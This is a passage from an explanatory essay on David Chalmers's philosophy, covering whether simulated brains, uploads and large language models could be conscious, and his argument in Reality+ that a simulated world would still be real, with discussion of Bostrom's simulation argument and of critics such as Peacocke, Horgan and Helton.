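The analogy doesn't settle the question, because a simulated rainstorm leaves out water, and nobody knows what a simulated brain leaves out. Chalmers responds to the biological view that nobody has explained why carbon chemistry should be needed. He also argues that if no chip could ever do a neuron's job, nobody could build the silicon copy, but a principle about perfect copies would still be true. The principle would then be of no use to anyone hoping to build a conscious machine. Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if machines become more brain-like or life-like.

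### A conflict with integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives a more exact reason to doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious. The theory looks at the physical hardware, whatever program it is running. Koch points out that a neuron's signal goes to tens of thousands of other neurons, while a digital computer shuttles packets of electrons among a handful of transistors. He concludes that the integrated information of digital computers is negligible and that they will never be sentient. Tononi told Kuhn that a perfect digital copy of a brain would probably be a zombie that everyone mistook for you, "but you wouldn't be there". (Koch had once told Kuhn the opposite. In 2012 he called himself a functionalist and said that a good enough software reconstruction of the brain's wiring would be conscious.)

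Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance implies the opposite about the same computer. If the program reproduces every neuron's states and the neurons' effects on one another, and this gives the machine the brain's functional organization, the machine should have the brain's experiences too. Yet in the "Physics of Consciousness" clip, Chalmers treats integrated information theory's link between integration and experience as "just kind of a basic law of the universe". That law, as Tononi and Koch understand it, is incompatible with his own principle.

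Chalmers and Koch might agree about a brain of chips wired exactly as the neurons were, since Koch has said that the relationships matter, not the material. They would disagree once a single processor took over the work of many chips, as the last worker does in Chalmers's Chinese Room. The hardware would become less integrated, while the functional organization and everything the system said about its experiences stayed the same. Integrated information theory would then predict the sort of mismatch between experience and report that Chalmers finds implausible in Joe.

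A defender of the theory can deny that the processor really has the brain's organization. Tononi and Koch say that a simulated brain is only virtual, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. Chalmers requires only that the machine have physical states that affect one another in the right pattern, and he accepts that marks on paper could have that pattern. He could also look for a different law, based on integration in the functional organization instead of the hardware. He mentioned Tononi's theory to Kuhn as an example of a rigorous theory that doesn't reduce consciousness to something else, so he may not be attached to its details.

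### Would an upload be you?

Mind uploading would reproduce a brain's functional organization in a computer. If Chalmers is right, the upload would be conscious and, at the moment of copying, would have the same kind of experiences as the original, though it could still be a different person.

Kuhn worries that any process that can copy him once can copy him five times. Each copy would insist that it was Robert Kuhn, and so would the original. He bets that the original would feel no different and that the copies would be like extremely close twins, who begin to diverge at once. If he is right, destroying the original would end his awareness, however sure the copies were that he had survived. The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She thinks an upload would be "an unwitting imposter" because a person has to be continuous in space and time.

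Their objections work best against uploading all at once, when a machine scans a brain and starts a copy elsewhere. In gradual uploading, as in the basketball case, chips would replace the neurons inside a person's head over months or years. There would be no second person claiming to be the original, and by Chalmers's argument the person's experience would never dim. Both methods could end with the same organization in the same kind of hardware, so anyone who thinks only the final organization matters should be equally happy with either. A person who thinks survival requires continuity could accept the gradual method and refuse the scan.

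Chalmers touches on this in his 1995 paper, in a caveat about the switch. He has the backup circuit replace a tenth of the brain, or perhaps as much as a quarter. If it replaced half, he says, someone could reasonably suggest that flipping the switch creates a new person, who would unsurprisingly notice no change. That worry would be greater if the whole brain were replaced at once. Gradual replacement doesn't permanently solve Kuhn's problem, though, because a technician could presumably copy a mind once it was running on chips.

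Kuhn puts the brain at about 86 billion neurons with at least 500 trillion connections between them, and he expects mind uploading to take centuries, if not millennia. In Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, Chalmers, who was then 50, said he didn't think he would get the chance to live forever.

### Are language models conscious?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text, at first just to predict the next word. Under organizational invariance, a copy of a conscious system is also conscious. But a language model doesn't copy the organization of anybody's brain, so Chalmers needs other evidence to judge whether it is conscious.

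*Minds of machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reports that if Chalmers had talked to a system like ChatGPT in the 1990s, before anyone knew how it might work, he would have thought there was a good chance it was conscious. Knowing how such systems work made him more doubtful. His paper *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) grew out of a talk he gave at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the paper, he judged it "somewhat unlikely" that the models of the time were conscious. He said they lacked recurrent processing (in which signals loop back through a system), a global workspace, and the unified goals of a single agent. He thought it quite possible that developers would overcome these obstacles within a decade or so, and he thought people should take seriously the possibility that later models would be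 conscious.

Chalmers discussed the question again with the journalist Chris Hayes in MS NOW's *The AI End Game* (2026), a podcast episode released on 2 June. According to the network's description, he argues that nothing prevents machines from becoming truly conscious. He is more careful in an unofficial transcript of the video version, Why Is This Happening?'s *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026), where he says that most people in the field think current systems are probably not conscious, but that nobody understands consciousness well enough to show it either way.

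A machine's ability to hold a good conversation is no longer strong evidence that it is conscious. Chalmers mentioned a chatbot that passed for human 74 per cent of the time in five-minute tests, although he thought an expert with two hours could still tell the difference. When he was a student, he said, everyone would have assumed that such a machine was conscious. But developers train these systems to imitate what people write, which offers another explanation for why they talk as though they had an inner life. Block said on Mindscape that he would be more convinced by an AI that expressed a first-person point of view without having learned from people who have one. In Edge's *The Language of Mind*, Chalmers suggested looking for the mechanisms that make humans say they are puzzled by consciousness, partly because the results might apply to AI.

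He also challenged the sceptics. He told Hayes that scientists can explain much of human behaviour without mentioning consciousness, yet humans are conscious. He asks anyone who is sure that language models aren't conscious to name the "X-factor" the models lack. For each candidate, he says, we can't be confident that consciousness requires it, and often we can't be confident that the models lack it. Some candidates are already weaker objections because models now process images and sound, developers are connecting them to robot bodies, and AI agents make long-term plans. Of the three obstacles in his 2023 paper, he returned only to agency, not to recurrent processing or the global workspace, and he was unsure whether goals that humans have trained into a system amount to a genuine will.

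Chalmers also told Hayes that if the sceptics are right, we already have "a kind of philosophical zombie in our midst". He uses "zombie" more loosely here than in his argument against materialism, since a chatbot is not a physical duplicate of a person. If a chatbot has no experience, then sophisticated conversation doesn't require consciousness, which a materialist can accept.

He was more definite about future systems. He expects AI to match or surpass the best humans at many intellectual tasks, and is "tentatively inclined to yes" on whether those systems will be conscious. He thinks people will very likely recognise some AI systems as conscious within 50 years, and may look back uneasily at how we treated earlier ones, because a system that can suffer deserves our concern. Kurzweil made a similar prediction on *Closer To Truth* in 2007, telling Kuhn that computers would one day claim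 to be conscious and join the debate about whether they were. Chalmers now gets several emails a day from people who believe they have met a conscious mind in ChatGPT or Claude, and who often attach the conversations as proof.

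## If we live in a simulation, is our world real?

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that we are, and always have been, in a computer simulation. In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) argues that we can never know that we are not in one, but that the tables and trees around us are real either way. People often assume instead that these things would be illusions if the hypothesis were true.

Kuhn and Chalmers discussed *Reality+* in a long conversation about virtual worlds. According to Closer To Truth, they talked about whether our world might be simulated, whether life in a virtual one can be meaningful and valuable, and what digital technology implies for our ideas about knowledge and existence. Chalmers sets out his arguments on these topics in the book and in later replies to critics. In his *video (and audio)* list, he describes the 2019 interview "Is the Universe Mathematical?" as being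 about mathematics, consciousness and fundamental reality. *Reality+* has a chapter on whether reality is a mathematical structure, and his argument that simulated tables are real depends on a related claim about physics.

### How likely is it that we are simulated?

*Closer To Truth* had covered this question in an episode of its 2008 season called "Could Our Universe Be a Fake?". The listed guests were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the novelist David Brin, Kurzweil, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the astronomer Martin Rees. Chalmers was not among them. Bostrom had published the best-known argument on the subject in 2003. In *Is Our Universe a Fake?*, an article based on an episode of the series, Kuhn summarises it as three possibilities: either all civilizations die out before their technology matures, or all the mature ones lose interest in creating simulations,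 or we are living in a simulation.

The argument rests on the share of all people who are simulated. Let *f* be the share of civilizations that run simulations of people like their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number of simulations each of them runs. There are then, on average, *fN* simulated histories for every unsimulated one. If all histories contain the same number of people, the simulated share of all people is *fN*/(*fN* + 1).

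If one civilization in a hundred runs such simulations, and each of those runs 1,000, then *fN* is 10 and 10/11 of all people, or about 91 per cent, are simulated. Other values give very different answers.

| *f* | *N* | *fN* | Share of people who are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% |

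Kuhn writes that if even one civilization anywhere could run these simulations, we would almost certainly be in one. That is too strong, because *N* has to be large enough to make up for a small *f*. If only one civilization in a million ran simulations, and it ran 1,000, about one person in a thousand would be simulated.

The fraction gives the probability that we are simulated only if we have no evidence about which group we belong to. The fraction also depends on what future computers could do. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom bases his assumption about this on current theories of the physical limits of computation. But if we are in a simulation, the physics we have studied may not be the physics of the world that contains the computer. The physicist Paul Davies told Kuhn something similar about multiple universes, arguing that nobody can use "fake physics" to show that they exist.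 This objection arises only if we are simulated, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to deny that we are.

The argument also assumes that simulated people are conscious. If they weren't, anyone who has experiences could conclude that he wasn't simulated. Kuhn finds this assumption far from obvious. He thinks people who accept it usually assume, unknowingly, that mental states are identical to brain states. Chalmers is an exception, since the laws he proposes would give a simulated brain experiences without making experience identical to brain activity.

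Kuhn doesn't believe we are in a simulation, but he has trouble saying where the argument fails. He says that rejecting one of its premises would mean rejecting it for every civilization at every time, which makes no sense to him. This is less of a problem for the premise about consciousness than he suggests, because if a law of nature prevented computer programs from having experiences, it would do so for every civilization subject to that law.

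In *Reality+*, Chalmers put the chance that we are simulated at 25 per cent or more. He allows for "sim blockers", his term for reasons why there might be few simulated people like us. His main conclusion, that we could never be sure we are not in a simulation, doesn't depend on an exact figure. A simulator could presumably fake any evidence that our world is unsimulated, even the antics of a cat. We could, however, discover that we are in a simulation if the simulators revealed themselves or if, as Minsky suggested to Kuhn, physicists found rounding errors in the laws of nature.

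The philosopher Christopher Peacocke disagrees. He argues that when he sees a cube, his evidence includes the fact that he is seeing one. Someone in a simulation would lack that evidence because, in his view, simulations contain no real cubes. Chalmers answers with an analogy in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a set of replies published in 2024. Suppose you know that in nine countries out of ten, all the zebras in zoos are holograms, and you have no reason to think your own country is special. Even if you are looking at a real zebra, you should be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. Similarly, if you knew that the tables in nine worlds out of ten were simulated, seeing a table shouldn't reassure you that it isn't simulated. The reply is persuasive only if you already think that a substantial share of people like us may be simulated. Chalmers therefore needs Bostrom's argument, including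 its assumption about consciousness, to answer Peacocke.

### How could a table be made of bits?

In the film *The Matrix*, a child inside a simulation tells the hero that there is no spoon. Chalmers thinks the child should have said that there is a digital spoon. On his view, a spoon in a simulation is a pattern of bits in a computer, just as an ordinary spoon is a pattern of atoms and quarks. Both exist, and people can pick them up and use them.

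This gives Chalmers a reply to an argument for scepticism that he adapts from Descartes. The argument's premises are that we don't know that we are not in a virtual world and that nothing in a virtual world is real, and its conclusion is that we don't know that anything is real. Most philosophers who resist the argument deny the first premise, but Chalmers accepts it and denies the second. He holds that tables are patterns of bits if we are in a simulation and something else if we are not. They are real either way, so we can know that there are tables without knowing whether they are made of bits.

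His case depends on the claim that physics describes only the structure of things, meaning how they are related and what they do to one another. Physics describes an electron by properties such as mass and charge, and those properties by their effects, including how two electrons push each other apart. A computer running a perfect simulation would store information about two electrons and keep updating it so that they moved apart in the same way. Something in the computer would then play the role of an electron. If being an electron is no more than playing this role, the simulation contains electrons, and therefore atoms and tables too. Chalmers states the principle for light: "Photons are whatever play the photon role."

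The same claim about physics left the gap in Chalmers's zombie argument, where the hidden nature of matter could turn out to be experience, while in a simulation it could turn out to be bits. Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet also looks different given this claim. The storm wouldn't wet the computer, but it would soak the simulated people caught in it, in the only sense of "soak" that physics provides.

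"Structure" has to mean more than a mathematical pattern. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that a purely abstract structure can be found in any collection with the right number of objects, so saying that the world has one gives almost no information about it. Philosophers who hold this kind of view therefore usually add a requirement, such as that the parts of the structure be related by cause and effect. A running computer can meet this requirement because its earlier states cause its later ones, whereas a printed list of the same numbers can't.

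The philosopher Terry Horgan rejects the whole approach. He thinks it is intuitively clear that a brain in a vat, fed the experiences of an ordinary life, would have mostly false beliefs about its surroundings. He also holds that experience acquaints us directly with space, so when we say a table is a metre wide, we mean more than that it plays some role. Chalmers replies that if this were right, a physical theory could describe the world's mathematical structure correctly, predict every experiment and still be false because the world lacked the kind of space we seem to experience. He finds it more attractive to call such a theory true.

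But Chalmers gives Horgan's intuition some weight. We naturally experience an apple as covered in a simple, primitive redness, and space as one absolute container for everything. Chalmers calls these "Edenic" colour and space, after the Garden of Eden, and agrees that a simulation would have neither, so beliefs that they exist would be false. He argues that the world physics describes also lacks them, whether or not it is simulated. Scientists found long ago that apples have no primitive redness, and relativity did away with absolute space, but apples are still red and the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. Horgan accepts something like this for colour, but he thinks space really is as we experience it, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

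Peacocke's objection to the structural step is harder to answer. He imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which sounds can move and change pitch. Sounds affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then does much of what a third dimension of space does, but it still isn't space.

Chalmers changes the example by supposing that our own world had always been like this, and that pitch also caused our experiences of where things are along the third dimension. If scientists told us so, he thinks we would say they had discovered what that dimension was made of. This seems right, but he is less sure what to say when pitch affects only motion and interaction. His own account therefore identifies space partly by the experiences it causes, and he says he isn't a structuralist about consciousness. This reliance on experience is awkward for physicists who hope to explain how space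 arises from something non-spatial, because they would rather not mention experience.

### Are virtual objects only make-believe?

Some philosophers, including Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, argue that virtual objects are fictions. They accept that the computer contains bits, but they treat those bits as props in a game of make-believe, like a real stick that a child pretends is a sword.

Chalmers replies that a virtual sofa is a pattern of bits, and that people who use the sofa are interacting with that pattern. He agrees that virtual furniture differs from ordinary furniture, and that a newcomer who mistook one for the other would be wrong. He says experienced users know what they are dealing with and are under no illusion.

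The fictional view still seems right about many video games. When a virtual dragon kills a player's character, the bits are real, but there is no dragon and nobody has died. The view is much less plausible for a lifelong simulation, because the inhabitants aren't pretending and have always used the word "sofa" for digital sofas.

### Would a simulated life be worth less?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He thought you should refuse to plug in for life, because you wouldn't really be doing those things. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 77 per cent said they would refuse and 13 per cent would accept. Nozick later extended his objection to virtual reality, writing in *Forbes* in 2000 that its contents wouldn't be truly real even if everybody shared them.

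Chalmers points out that ordinary virtual reality differs from Nozick's machine in three ways. Users know they are in it, other people can be there with them, and nobody has scripted what they will do. They can make real choices and real friends, as some already do in *Second Life*, an online world that opened in 2003. He concedes that today's virtual worlds lack much of what matters, including touch, eating and drinking, and birth and death. People in a lifelong simulation wouldn't know they were in one, but they could still share it with other people and act without a script.

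The philosopher Grace Helton worries that other people might not exist in a simulation. She argues that simulators might give a mind to just one inhabitant and fill the rest of the world with convincing imitations. This could take fewer resources and be kinder, since fewer beings would suffer. If we are in a simulation like that, the people we love don't love us back. Chalmers's argument about tables doesn't remove this worry, because a simulation could reproduce everything a friend does without anyone feeling anything. Chalmers accepts that such a life would be very bad. He thinks the absence of other minds would be worse than our not knowing they were absent.

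Chalmers doubts, though, that we are likely to be living in a simulation with only one conscious inhabitant. In his example, one simulation has a billion conscious inhabitants and a million others have one each. A conscious person picked at random is a thousand times more likely to be in the crowded simulation, even though the others far outnumber it.

The same arithmetic affects Bostrom's fraction, because he assumes that each simulated history contains as many people as an unsimulated one. The example that gave 91 per cent had ten simulations for each civilization. If each simulation had only one conscious inhabitant, there would be ten simulated people for the billions in an unsimulated history, and the chance of being simulated would be close to zero.

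Chalmers is tempted to say that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one in a world with the same structure and minds. He says "roughly" because contact with nature, or with the most basic level of reality, may be valuable in itself. Because a simulation might be a lonely one, he also allows that each of us may have some reason to hope we are not in a simulation.
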